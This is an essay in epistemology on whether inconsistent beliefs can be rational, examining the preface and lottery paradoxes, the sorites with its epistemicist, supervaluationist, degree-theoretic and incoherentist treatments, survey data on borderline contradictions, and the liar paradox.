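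Clarke also considers an ideal author who can weigh all her claims and her fallibility in a single context. He thinks she should believe only that each claim is probably true. He supports this with the example of a basketball game that is very unlikely to end in a draw. One expert says that team A will not win, and another says that team B will not win. Clarke is right that nobody should believe both experts and also believe that one of the teams will win. But these three beliefs form a minimal inconsistent set, so at least one of them must have a credence of 2/3 or lower. Defenders of rational inconsistency also reject this combination, and the example gives no reason to reject an inconsistent set of 301 beliefs that all have credences above 0.95.

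Perhaps the author never fully believes the preface either. In *This paper surely contains some errors*, Kim points out that authors hardly ever write "there are errors in this book", and instead write that there are "bound to be" or "undoubtedly" errors. Kim compares this with a physics student who says, "But surely quantum mechanics is false." The student doesn't have the evidence to say flatly that it is false, but is pointing to evidence he expects to exist. On this reading, a preface expresses the author's fallibility without expressing a belief that the book contains an error.

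Kim's point weakens the argument based on what authors write, but not the argument based on their evidence. An author's record of past mistakes supports the belief that her work contains an error, however she words her apology.

Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, says the author can keep both beliefs if each is tied to its own evidence. The book is probably free of errors given all her checking and the referees' reports, but probably not given the errors found in her earlier books. He compares this to an election in which a conservative prime minister is likely given that the two main parties have long alternated in office, but unlikely given the exit polls. Both statements about probability can be true because they refer to different evidence.

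Someone who has seen both the historical record and the polls still has to decide whom to expect to win, and Jacquette concedes that the paradox returns if the author assesses the book on all her evidence at once. He expects the evidence of error to outweigh the other evidence in most cases. But an author who agrees believes that her book contains an error, while her evidence for each of the 300 claims is as good as before. Jacquette's version also begins with the belief that the whole book is free of errors, which the author need not hold. Her credence in that is only 0.049, even though she is confident of every claim in the book.

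### Asking for more than high probability

Another way to protect consistency is to deny that a high probability is enough for belief. Pollock does this for the lottery, arguing that the arguments about individual tickets defeat one another. He calls this collective defeat, and applies it whenever a person has equally good independent reasons for each member of a minimal inconsistent set.

Kevin Korb objected that almost any ordinary belief can be turned into a lottery. Suppose that it will probably stay dry tomorrow. We can divide both dry and wet weather into thousands of precise patterns, all about equally improbable. One of them must occur, so collective defeat seems to stop us from ruling out any of them, including the wet ones, and then we cannot believe that it will stay dry. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* answers that a justified belief in dry weather rules out all the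 wet patterns by itself. The smallest inconsistent set then contains only the beliefs that rule out dry patterns, so collective defeat removes only those.

Pollock protects the author's 300 claims from the same principle by having her drop the belief that the book contains an error. He argues that confirming 299 of the claims would reduce the probability of an error from 0.951 to 0.01, which he thinks undercuts her reason for believing there is one. But nothing then prevents her from combining her claims and concluding that the entire book is true, which has a probability of 0.049.

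*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* gives a counterexample that applies the same reasoning to a lottery with a million tickets, in which one draw in every hundred has no winning ticket. Before the draw, the probability that some ticket will win is 0.99. If 999,999 tickets turn out to have lost, it falls to about 0.0001. The test that removed the author's belief in an error therefore also requires a player to drop the belief that someone will win. She may then believe that all million tickets will lose, despite a 99 per cent chance that one will win.

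In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) makes a more systematic proposal that keeps conjunction closure, consistency and the Lockean thesis. It requires a person's strongest belief to be stable, meaning that it must remain more likely than not whatever she learns that is compatible with it. Everything else she believes must follow from this belief, so her beliefs cannot conflict.

Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of three people committed a burglary, and her credences are 0.5 for Adams, 0.3 for Brown and 0.2 for Cole. She may believe "Adams or Brown did it" because the belief would stay more probable than not even after the worst news compatible with it, which is that Adams is innocent. Brown's probability would then be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If her credences for Brown and Cole were 0.25 each, the same news would raise Brown's probability only to 0.5, and she could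 not hold the belief. In general, each possibility that a belief leaves open must be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together.

In a fair lottery of 300 tickets, the belief that ticket 17 will lose fails the test, because it excludes one possibility with a probability of 1/300 and leaves open others that are no more probable. But if the player divides the possibilities into two, "17 wins" and "17 loses", the belief passes easily. Leitgeb accepts that rational belief depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, and this dependence is the main drawback of his theory.

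His condition has a severe drawback in the preface case. The table shows the results of applying it to the book of 300 independent claims, using three ways of dividing the possibilities.

| How the author divides the possibilities | Her strongest stable belief |
|---|---|
| Claim 17 is true, or it is false | Claim 17 is true |
| By the number of errors in the book | There are at most six errors |
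| By exactly which claims are true | At least one of the 300 claims is true |

The last result is so weak because the book could contain several errors in a huge number of ways, which together are more probable than any one of them. The middle result is more reasonable and resembles Leitgeb's view that the author believes only that the great majority of her claims are true. Lissia and Sprenger object that such an author does not believe any specific claim in her book. A defender of rational inconsistency can allow her to believe all 300 claims and also that the book contains at most six errors.

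### Knowing that one's beliefs conflict

Sharon Ryan defends a weaker requirement in *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991). She argues that a person can rationally hold an inconsistent set of beliefs, but not one that she knows to be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, was not irrational to believe his axioms before 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. After reading the letter, he could not rationally go on believing them all.

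The preface seems to be a counterexample to the second half, since its author knows about the conflict from the start. Ryan responds, as Kim reports it, that when an author's record is bad enough to justify believing that there is an error, it may also make it irrational for her to believe each of the claims. This works for an author who usually gets a tenth of her facts wrong, but not for the author of the 300 claims, because her record is no worse than her credences predict, which is the same reason already given against New.

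Ryan's condition also makes the rationality of inconsistent beliefs depend heavily on whether the person notices the inconsistency. Suppose an author believes all 300 claims in her book and has separately concluded that the book contains a mistake, but has never put the two thoughts together. On this view, her beliefs would become irrational when she did, although she would learn nothing that counts against any particular claim. Frege learned more from Russell's derivation, which used only a few principles and so gave him a definite place to look for the fault. Gilbert Harman, who wrote on how people should revise their beliefs, thought it sometimes reasonable to live with a known inconsistency.

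### Combining beliefs under a condition

The remaining proposal gives up some consistency to save more of ordinary reasoning. Lissia and Sprenger take it from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, which has long dealt with conflicting duties. Their example is Laura, a perfectionist historian whose therapist advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her next book. Each claim is important, so for each one she ought to report it correctly, but she also ought to include a mistake. If all these obligations could be combined into one, she would be obliged to do the impossible.

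Some deontic logicians therefore let a person combine two obligations only when doing both is permissible. Lissia and Sprenger adopt the same rule for belief. Someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B", unless she already believes it is false. An author who thinks that exactly one of her book's 300 claims is false can combine any 299 of them, but not all 300, because she believes that they are not all true. No contradiction follows, and she can still reason from several premises at once in most situations.

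In this system, a high credence is sufficient for belief but no longer necessary. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, so the author must believe whatever has a probability above 0.95 and reject whatever has a probability below 0.05. A conjunction of 298 of her claims has a probability of 0.05004, so she doesn't have to reject it, and if she doesn't, the rule for combining beliefs leads her to believe it. Lissia and Sprenger consider believing some statements below the threshold a reasonable trade-off, but this one has about a 95% chance of being false.

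They offer a further rule for purely statistical cases such as lotteries, which forbids believing anything less likely than its negation. The author could adopt this rule for her book too, but the system also does not let her suspend judgement about any conjunction of her claims. She would therefore have to believe every conjunction of 68 claims, with a probability of 0.505, and disbelieve every conjunction of 69, with a probability of 0.4998. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the same rule would require her to believe that the winning ticket is among the first 501.

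Kyburg's approach avoids these results because it counts the risk that each added premise brings. The advantage of Lissia and Sprenger's proposal is that its rules for belief do not mention probability, as they wanted. But the author in their example still has inconsistent beliefs, since she believes all 300 claims and also believes that they are not all true. The proposal is therefore more a compromise with the defenders of rational inconsistency than a reply to them.

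### Consistency as a by-product of evidence

A disagreement about why consistency matters at all underlies these replies. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Niko Kolodny argues against the idea that our beliefs are required simply to fit together, which he calls the "Myth of Formal Coherence". Someone deciding whether to believe that it will rain looks at the sky and the forecast, and she gains nothing by also asking whether the belief would make her consistent. Perfectly consistent beliefs can all be false, and a person can become consistent by dropping a true belief and keeping a false one.

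Kolodny can still explain why inconsistency is usually a bad sign. The same evidence cannot adequately support both a statement and its negation, so a person who believes both must have misjudged the evidence for at least one. Her error is the misjudgement, and the inconsistency is only a symptom of it. If this explanation covers every case of irrational inconsistency, a separate requirement of consistency is unnecessary.

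In *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, Worsnip argues that rationality requires both responding properly to evidence and, separately, having attitudes that fit together. A person who denies climate change despite overwhelming evidence may have consistent beliefs, so consistency clearly doesn't guarantee a proper response to evidence. Worsnip uses the preface to argue that someone can also respond properly to the evidence and still have inconsistent beliefs.

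Worsnip doesn't defend conjunction closure, which would require the author to treat as true something she thinks is probably false. Consistency requires less, because she can satisfy it by having no belief about whether there is an error. He sees nothing incoherent in withholding belief from a very probable statement.

Against Kolodny, Worsnip then asks whether the author's evidence requires, permits or forbids her to believe that there is an error. If it requires or permits this belief, she can have inconsistent beliefs without misjudging any evidence, and Kolodny's explanation does not cover the case. If it forbids the belief, something must explain why, given that the probability of an error is 0.951. Worsnip can find only one explanation, which is that the belief would make her inconsistent. Consistency would then help determine what counts as proper use of the evidence, whereas Kolodny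 treats it as a by-product of using evidence properly.

Kolodny's supporters can still say that the author's inconsistency is not irrational in any sense. Worsnip replies that anyone who cites the preface to show this is assuming the answer. The case shows that her beliefs respect her evidence, which settles the matter only if rationality requires nothing more. He is right, but his reply does not prove that rationality requires more, either. A weaker requirement that bans contradictory pairs and incoherent credences would also explain the obvious cases just as well.

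Worsnip also acknowledges that if evidence requires the author to hold all 301 beliefs and consistency forbids it, she cannot be fully rational whatever she does. He knows of no way to decide which requirement should take priority. John MacFarlane reached a similar view in 2004 and suggested that such an author should look for more evidence until she finds the mistake. Lissia and Sprenger point out that there may be no more evidence to find, since the historical sources run out.

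Daoust (2020), in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, partly reconciles Kolodny's view with the accuracy argument by distinguishing a reason against being inconsistent from a reason for being consistent. An excellent reason not to drink gin is not a reason to drink petrol, even though petrol is not gin. Similarly, the accuracy argument gives a reason to avoid believing both a statement and its negation, but it does not recommend every consistent set of beliefs, since some are entirely false. Kolodny can therefore be right that there is no reason to be consistent as such, even though there is a reason not to hold contradictory pairs of beliefs. Daoust's argument covers only such pairs and does not extend to the preface author, because no alternative is guaranteed to be more accurate than her 301 beliefs.

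### A philosopher's whole set of views

Makinson's second example was a philosopher who expects some of his present views to be wrong. All his views about philosophy together take the place of the book, and this changes how well the replies work.

Simon Evnine argued in 1999 that believing "something I believe is false" does not amount to denying any particular list of beliefs, because a person may not know exactly what she believes. As Clarke notes, this reply fails for an author, such as the historian, who can read through her own book and list its claims. It is much more plausible for a person's whole outlook, which nobody has written down. But Williams's Modesty sentence refers to all of a person's other beliefs without listing them, and makes the full set inconsistent anyway. And once the philosopher publishes a list of her positions, or answers a long questionnaire, Evnine's reply fails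 for her as it does for the historian.

Clarke's advice to believe only "probably" also suits philosophy better than history. A historian who has seen the parish register can be nearly certain of a date of birth, whereas a philosopher who thinks free will is compatible with determinism knows that equally able colleagues have read the same arguments and disagree. If her credence in such a view is 0.8, she may do better not to believe it outright, and then it cannot make her full beliefs inconsistent. This is probably the best consistent option for contested theories, but it would be a strange way to treat the many philosophical views that almost nobody disputes, such as that other people have minds or that slavery was wrong.

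Pollock's solution does badly here because it would lead the philosopher to conclude that all her views are correct, which Makinson found rash. Leitgeb's would let her believe that most of them are right, but when she considered them all together, she could believe few or none in particular. Ryan's requirement would make her give up some belief as soon as she recognised the conflict, but it doesn't specify which one. Restricted closure remains useful because it lets her argue from several of her views at once, but it leaves her beliefs inconsistent.

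Philosophical views also tend to be true or false together. Someone who is wrong about whether there are moral facts is likely to be wrong about several other questions in ethics. If a person holds 59 independent views, each with a credence of 0.95, the chance that at least one is false is just over 0.95. If the views are correlated, the chance is lower, and she may need to hold many more of them before she should believe that at least one is false.

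None of this helps a philosopher who accepts all four of the conflicting statements about justification. Her list is short, she knows what is on it, and if her credences in the four are coherent, they cannot all exceed 0.75. If the threshold for belief is higher than that, both the defenders of consistency and the defenders of the preface author would tell her to stop believing at least one of the statements.

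## The sorites: inconsistent views about vague words

The sorites argument can also run downwards, from a heap of 10,000 grains of sand to no grains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The argument works for any word with a blurred boundary, such as "tall", "bald" or "blue", as long as someone can line up cases in which neighbours barely differ and the word clearly applies at one end but not at the other. The cases in the middle are borderline, and more evidence does not settle them. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives the example of the maximum height of a short man, which nobody could discover by measuring more men.

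### Ten thousand premises or one

The long form of the argument has a separate premise for each step: if 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 do; if 9,999 do, then 9,998 do; and so on down to 0. Starting from the claim that 10,000 grains make a heap, 10,000 applications of modus ponens lead to the conclusion that 0 grains make a heap. The 10,000 premises, together with the claims that 10,000 grains make a heap and that 0 grains don't, form a minimal inconsistent set of 10,002 statements. The size limit that applied to the preface applies here too, so a person with coherent credences can give each statement a credence of 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999.

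Hardly anyone doubts the ends, so in practice people doubt the steps. If a person is certain of both ends, her doubts about the steps must add up to at least 1, but with 10,000 steps she can doubt each one by only 0.0001. Even if she suspects only 100 steps in the middle, she can have a credence of 0.99 in each of those and 1 in all the others. With a threshold of 0.95 for belief, she can believe every step and also believe that one of them is false. This is closer to the lottery than to the preface, because if the heap disappears at a single point, exactly one step is false, just as exactly one ticket wins.

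The short form replaces all the steps with one general premise, that removing a grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. The inconsistent set now has three members, whose credences can add up to no more than 2, so they cannot all be above 2/3. Someone with a credence of 0.999 in each of the claims about the two ends must have a credence of at most 0.002 in the general premise, which means she must be almost certain that it is false.

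Unlike the sorites, the preface has no short form that people believe. The author's 300 claims can be compressed into "everything in this book is true", but she rejects that. Keefe (2021) points out in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* that most people find the general premise of the sorites as compelling as any single step. Her example is a line of men, starting at seven feet tall, in which each man is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before. People have never thought about the 237th man in particular, but they accept that if he is tall then so is the next man, because a hundredth of an inch is too little to matter. The same reason applies at every step in the line.

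Keefe seems right about this, so the ordinary speaker can't use the author's excuse. The speaker's conflict is between three beliefs, and small risks of error spread over thousands of steps cannot explain it.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, who defended this view at length in 1994, rejects the general premise. He holds that some number of grains, say 4,217, makes a heap although one grain fewer does not, and that nobody can ever find out which number it is. He keeps classical logic. On his view, every statement about heaps is either true or false, and exactly one of the 10,000 steps is false.

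Williamson thinks that the way people use the word "heap" fixes its boundary, but in a manner too complicated for anyone to work out. Looking harder wouldn't help, he argues, because knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a heap needs at least 4,217 grains, and someone sees a pile of exactly that many and calls it a heap. She is right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same about 4,216 grains and been wrong. She therefore doesn't know that the pile is a heap. She can know that a pile is a heap only if slightly smaller piles are heaps too.

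A reasoner who agrees with Williamson should believe both ends and deny the general premise. She can still be very confident of each step, since her doubt about it is ordinary uncertainty about whether the unknown boundary falls there. If she believes all the steps outright, her beliefs are inconsistent in the same way as the lottery player's, and anyone who defends the lottery player should defend her too.

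Many people cannot accept the boundary itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters of epistemicism grant that it is intuitively implausible. It also seems to explain one mystery with two more, namely patterns of use that nobody can fully know and an unknowable rule that turns them into a boundary. And speakers may be equally reluctant to call a certain man thin and to call him not thin, in which case it is hard to see how their usage could settle whether he is thin. Williamson replies that a statement is false whenever it is not true, so an even split makes "he is thin" false. Other philosophers dispute whether this reply is enough.

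### Truth on every way of sharpening the word

Kit Fine denies that usage has picked out a boundary. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), he argues that making a vague sentence more precise should never change its truth value. But a borderline sentence would become true if we made it precise in one way and false if we made it precise in another, so as it stands it is neither true nor false.

Suppose there were just three acceptable cutoffs for a heap, at 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 grains. A pile of 6,000 grains is a heap by all three, so the statement that it is a heap is true. A pile of 2,000 is a heap by none, so the statement is false. A pile of 4,500 is a heap by two of the three, so the statement is neither true nor false.

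The general premise is false on every sharpening, because each one has a cutoff somewhere. But the cutoff is in a different place each time, so no particular step is false on all of them. On this approach, called supervaluationism, it is therefore true that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but it isn't true of any particular number that it is the smallest. Critics say this concedes Williamson's sharp boundary. Supervaluationists answer that a sharp boundary would have to be at a particular number. Their answer is consistent, but accepting it means accepting a "some" statement with no true instance, which conflicts with how people ordinarily understand "some".

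Keefe takes supervaluationism, which she defends, to imply that we should reason only from premises that are true on every sharpening. "If a man is tall, anyone a hundredth of an inch taller is tall" passes this test, and the same sentence with "shorter" fails. She admits that this advice is less clear for premises that are true on only some sharpenings, as many of the individual steps are. Someone who applies the test strictly will not believe those steps. They will believe the two ends, the clear steps and the denial of the general premise. These beliefs are consistent, so they don't need the lottery player's defence.

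### Degrees that run out

In 1996, Dorothy Edgington built the comparison with the preface and the lottery into her theory of vagueness. She gives each statement a verity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close it is to being clearly true. A verity is different from a credence. Someone who has counted 4,500 grains does not doubt any fact about the pile, but the verity of "this is a heap" might still be 0.6. Edgington does not say where the numbers come from. Decock and Douven (2017) suggest they derive from how our concepts relate to one another.

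Verities combine like probabilities. Suppose Tim and Tek are both borderline cases of "tall", and Tim is slightly taller. The verity of "Tek is tall and Tim is not" is 0, because anyone who counts Tek as tall must count Tim as tall too. Many rival theories give an "and" statement the same value as its lower-valued half, so they give this plainly false sentence a value of about 0.5.

Suppose that the verity of "this is a heap" falls by 0.0001 with each grain removed, from 1 at 10,000 grains to 0 at none. Each step, read as denying that *n* grains make a heap while *n* − 1 do not, has a verity of 0.9999. Edgington adapts a theorem that Ernest Adams proved for probabilities. In her version, the verity of a valid argument's conclusion can fall short of 1 by no more than the premises' verities do in total, which is the same limit that Kyburg's theorem sets for conjunctions. The conclusion's verity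 can therefore have fallen by at most 0.05 after 500 steps, but it can have reached 0 after 10,000, even though every premise was almost clearly true. A reasoner can thus trust modus ponens for a short series of steps but should stop trusting it as the series gets long.

This account of the long form is attractive, and it treats someone who believes all the steps much as the previous defence treated the author. But the general premise has a verity of 0. If a single step seems true because it is nearly true, the theory needs a different explanation of why the general premise also seems true. Edgington holds that the long form is basic and that we understand the general premise through its instances, but Keefe's point about the 237th man casts doubt on this. Keefe also observes that a person can usually tell by introspection how confident she is, so the author can use her credences. Nobody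 can introspect the verity of a complicated sentence, and the general premise feels compelling even though its verity is 0.

Some other degree theories make the general premise nearly true by giving it the value of its least true instance. On these theories, a two-premise argument then leads from near-truths to a plain falsehood. On one common version, if A has a value of 0.5 and B has 0.2, "if A then B" has 0.7, so modus ponens leads from premises of 0.5 and 0.7 to a conclusion of 0.2. Edgington complains that anyone who gives up modus ponens for this reason can hardly reason with vague words at all.

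### Rules that nobody can follow to the end

Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, first looked for a fault in the reasoning. He decided that giving up modus ponens would destroy the meaning of "if", and that denying that a chain of valid steps is itself valid would destroy the idea of proof. He then considered sharpenings, and objected that this approach assumes words are vague only because nobody has bothered to make them precise. Some words would no longer serve their purpose if we made them precise.

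Dummett's main example is "red". People are supposed to be able to tell whether something is red by looking, so if two patches look exactly alike and one is red, the other must be red too. But the first and last items in a series can look different even when each item looks exactly like the next. Dummett imagines a clock whose minute hand jumps by 6 minutes of arc every second, watched by someone who cannot detect a turn of less than 24. Each position looks the same as the one before it, yet after four seconds the hand has visibly moved. Similarly, if a row of patches shades from red to blue so gradually that each looks exactly like the next, a speaker who follows the rule for "red" would have to call a blue patch red.

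Dummett concludes that the rules for such words are inconsistent. The general premise is correct according to the rules, and the paradox merely exposes the inconsistency. People can still use the words because they never follow the rules far enough to notice it.

Eklund, in *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019), defends a milder version. He compares speakers to a paint shop assistant told to put red paint in one corner, yellow paint in another, and any two similar jars in the same corner. If the shop stocks enough shades, the assistant cannot obey and will keep moving jars back and forth, as people go back and forth over borderline cases. In Eklund's view, knowing what "heap" means includes being disposed to accept conflicting principles. Not all of these principles are true, but heaps still exist, because the word refers to whatever comes closest to satisfying the principles, as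 a term from a mistaken scientific theory can refer to whatever fits the theory best. The account would also explain why every solution to the paradox seems unsatisfactory, since each one puts a boundary somewhere, which is incompatible with the word's meaning.

Terry Horgan likewise holds that the requirements for using vague words cannot all be satisfied together, but that the words are still legitimate and indispensable. He locates the conflict in the requirements for individual cases, and uses a non-classical logic to keep it from spreading to the requirements for a series as a whole. Hull (2005), in *Bipolar disorder*, objects that the logic fails to contain the conflict and that the requirements for a whole series are incoherent too.

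Eklund rightly separates Peter Unger from Dummett and Horgan, though philosophers often group the three together. Unger argued in 1979 that there are no heaps. He accepts the general premise and the claim that 0 grains are not a heap, but denies that 10,000 grains are a heap. His view is consistent, but the same reasoning implies that nobody is bald, rich or poor.

In *'Wang's Paradox'* (2007), which borrows Dummett's title, Crispin Wright doubts that rules of this kind govern our use of vague words. He thinks competent use is in a certain sense unprincipled. If so, the conflict is in the philosopher's description of what speakers do, and speakers themselves are not committed to an inconsistent rule.

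### Whether the ordinary speaker is irrational

All these views imply that someone who believes all three statements of the short form has inconsistent beliefs, but they differ on what has gone wrong.

| View | Which statement to give up | Why people believe all three |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | The general premise | They cannot find the boundary, so they assume there isn't one |
| Fine | The general premise | No particular step is false, so they assume that every step is true |
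| Edgington | The general premise | Each step is nearly true |
| Dummett | None, while the word keeps its present rules | The rules for the word support all three |
| Eklund | Some principle that knowing the word inclines people to accept | Knowing the word includes being disposed to accept them |
| Unger | "10,000 grains make a heap" | They assume that ordinary words apply to things |

None of this makes it rational to be nearly certain of all three, because no coherent credences allow it. Dummett and Eklund offer a different kind of excuse, which is that a speaker who has never met the paradox believes the general premise because she has learned the language properly. It would be harsh to call her careless. But explaining why competent people find something plausible gives them no evidence that it is true. Once a speaker has seen the argument, she has an excellent reason to doubt the general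 premise, because she has far better grounds for the claims about the two ends of the series.

She also has a good replacement for it: removing one grain from a heap almost always leaves a heap. This supports any given step nearly as well, and it is consistent with the verdicts at both ends of the series. It holds if there is a hidden boundary and also on every sharpening, because each sharpening has only one cutoff in 10,000 steps. Dummett would probably object that a weakened rule for "red" would no longer let us tell by looking whether something is red. That is a real problem for colour words, though a small one for heaps.

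A person can still find the original premise compelling after she has stopped believing it, much as two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after someone has measured them. If she reports that all three statements seem true to her and that she cannot say where the argument fails, her report is accurate and she has not contradicted herself.

### "Tall and not tall"

People might also be inconsistent about a single borderline case. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging in height from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. For each man, the students marked four statements, in random order, as true, false or "can't tell". These are the answers for the man who was 5 feet 11 inches tall.

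| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted the apparent contradiction than rejected it, and acceptance was highest for this man. Yet only three of the 76 marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as true. Of the 34 who accepted "tall and not tall", one accepted both halves, 19 accepted one half and rejected the other, and 11 rejected both. Most of these students therefore accepted a conjunction while rejecting at least one of its parts, which is the reverse of the preface paradox.

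Alxatib and Pelletier explain the answers by how people interpret one another in conversation. When people hear "tall" alone, they take it to mean tall on every reasonable standard, which a man of 5 feet 11 inches is not. "Tall and not tall" could never be true in this strong sense, so listeners take it in a weaker one, as tall on some standards and not on others. The sentence then means only that he is borderline, which is not a contradiction. This explanation is a very good fit for the 11 students who rejected both halves, but a weaker one for the 19 who accepted one half, since the strong sense should have led them to reject both.

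The answers also bear on epistemicism. In 1999 Nicolao Bonini and three colleagues, one of them Williamson, asked 652 students in Italy either for the smallest height that makes a man tall or for the greatest height at which he is not. In one trial the averages were about 178 and 167 centimetres. They attributed the gap to caution, arguing that people believe there is a boundary but don't know where it is, and would rather say too little than say something false. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that cautious people would have chosen "can't tell", but fewer than one in ten did so for "tall" or "not tall". Not knowing where a boundary is also gives no one a reason to say that a man is on both sides of it. This counts against epistemicism as a description of how people think, though a boundary could exist without anyone believing in it.

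Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, asked 149 students at the University of North Carolina about seven pairs of shapes, in which a circle came gradually closer to a square until it touched. Each student saw one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated it for every pair on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and reached 4.1 for the third. These averages understate how strongly individual students agreed, because students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline. Their highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half of them gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. Only 14 rated every pair 1, as someone who rejected every contradiction would.

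Ripley tested whether "near" changes its meaning halfway through the sentence by giving some students a version that uses the word only once, "The circle both is and isn't near the square". A word like "you" cannot change its reference when it appears only once. For example, "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" has to mean that they both see the same person. The shorter wording made no significant difference to the students' highest ratings, so the meaning of "near" probably does not shift in that way. The many ratings of 6 and 7 are hard to explain on theories that say a contradiction can be at most half true.

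Ripley thinks two explanations work best. The first is that the meaning of "near" stays fixed, but the student's standard for applying it shifts between judging the first half and the second. Égré has a mathematical model of a related idea, in which people perceive heights and loudness with some noise and apply "tall" or "loud" by a criterion that can shift. The second explanation is that a borderline circle really is both near and not near, and that the students saw this and said so. Ripley defends this dialetheist view of vagueness elsewhere. He concedes that the two explanations would be hard to tell apart by experiment, because a person's standard can shift without any outward sign.

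The line-up gives some reason to prefer an explanation without contradictory beliefs. Anyone who believed the man was both tall and not tall, with "and" in its usual sense, should have been willing to say each thing separately, but almost nobody was. Ripley's results cannot confirm this because each of his students rated only one sentence, and none judged the two halves separately.

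## The liar: inconsistencies that no one knows how to remove

A natural reply to "This sentence is false" is that it is neither true nor false. To close off that reply, logicians usually work with a slightly different sentence, here named L:

L: L is not true.

Classifying L as neither true nor false doesn't help, because a sentence that is neither is still not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction from L in a few steps, using assumptions that all look harmless.

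1. Either L is true or L is not true. (This is excluded middle: for any statement, either it or its negation holds.)
2. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L states, and L states that L is not true. So L is true and not true. (If a sentence S is true, then S.)
3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is exactly what L states, so L is true. Again L is true and not true. (If S, then the sentence S is true.)
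4. Both cases lead to the same place, so L is true and not true. (This is reasoning by cases.)
5. Every statement follows. (This is explosion.)

Steps 2 and 3 use the two halves of the truth rule: a sentence S is true if and only if S. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski made this rule central to the study of truth in the 1930s, and it is hard to see what "true" would mean without it. Both steps also join two statements with "and".

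Giving up excluded middle isn't enough to avoid the contradiction. Suppose L is true. Then it is not true, which contradicts the supposition, so by reductio L is not true. But L is the claim that it is not true, so L is true. This reasoning doesn't use excluded middle, so someone who gives it up has to restrict reductio as well.

Banning sentences that refer to themselves does not work either. Suppose Max says only "Agnes's claim is true", and Agnes says only "Max's claim is not true". Neither sentence mentions itself, yet if Max's claim is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it is. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined someone writing "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that she is in room 101. If she had written it next door, it would have been an ordinary remark. Saul Kripke concluded in 1975 that no test of a sentence's form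 or meaning could pick out the paradoxical ones, because whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on who said what and where.

### No room for small doubts

The preface author could believe all her claims because her doubt was spread thinly over 300 of them. With the liar there is almost nothing to spread it over. The truth rule's instance for L is "L is true if and only if L". Since L is the statement that L is not true, this amounts to

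L is true if and only if L is not true

and in classical logic any statement of the form "A if and only if not A" is a contradiction. Its only coherent credence is 0. The limit on minimal inconsistent sets gives the same answer, because with one member the highest possible threshold is (1 − 1)/1, or 0. We could count the fact that L is the sentence "L is not true" as a second member, but anyone can check that fact by reading the label, so it leaves no room for doubt.

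The truth rule gives two instances for Max and Agnes's conversation: Max's claim is true if and only if Agnes's is, and Agnes's claim is true if and only if Max's is not. Each instance is consistent alone, but together they are contradictory, so coherent credences in them can add up to no more than 1. Nobody with such credences can believe both at any threshold above 0.5, and nothing in the conversation favours one instance over the other.

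A weaker rule says that nearly every sentence S is true if and only if S. Like the weakened premise about heaps, it is consistent and good enough for daily life. But it doesn't tell us which sentences are the exceptions. Keeping as many instances as possible doesn't identify them either, because Vann McGee proved in 1992 that there are many conflicting ways to do that.

So we have to seriously doubt either a principle of logic or the truth rule, even though each seemed obvious. Credences are a poor tool for dividing that doubt, because the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every theorem of classical logic. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that excluded middle is to blame therefore cannot express this in coherent credences.

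### Keeping the inconsistency for now

Most people who meet the liar paradox have no solution and no time to look for one. Gilbert Harman wrote in *Change in View* (1986) that a person who finds her views inconsistent, and cannot see how to repair them without serious loss, may do best to "keep the inconsistency and try to avoid inferences that exploit it". His examples include the liar and the belief that not all of one's beliefs are true.

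This is an exception to a general policy. Feldman's (1989) review of the book lists among Harman's principles that people should try to avoid beliefs they recognise as inconsistent, and that they should change as little as possible when they have to change their minds. Harman's own solution to the liar was that the truth rule has exceptions, and he did not think that the paradox makes it reasonable to believe an outright contradiction. His advice is for someone who still accepts the truth rule and classical logic, has just seen that they conflict, and doesn't know which to amend. She can go on saying that a witness's testimony was true and reasoning by cases about train times, while refusing to draw any conclusions from L.

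Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic and mathematics, made a similar remark in an interview with Richard Marshall. He said that when people find an inconsistency in their beliefs, the most rational response is often to keep it, because they aren't sure how best to remove it. He thinks that managing such tensions is part of rationality, and that an emphasis on "being logical" hides this.

One objection is that such a person is using a paraconsistent logic without admitting it. She holds inconsistent beliefs, thinks she is entitled to them, and agrees that in classical logic they entail that the moon is made of cheese. If a friend walks her through the proof, she can't say she lacks the time or interest to draw the conclusion. She has to accept it, give up a belief, or say, as paraconsistent logicians do, that the conclusion doesn't follow.

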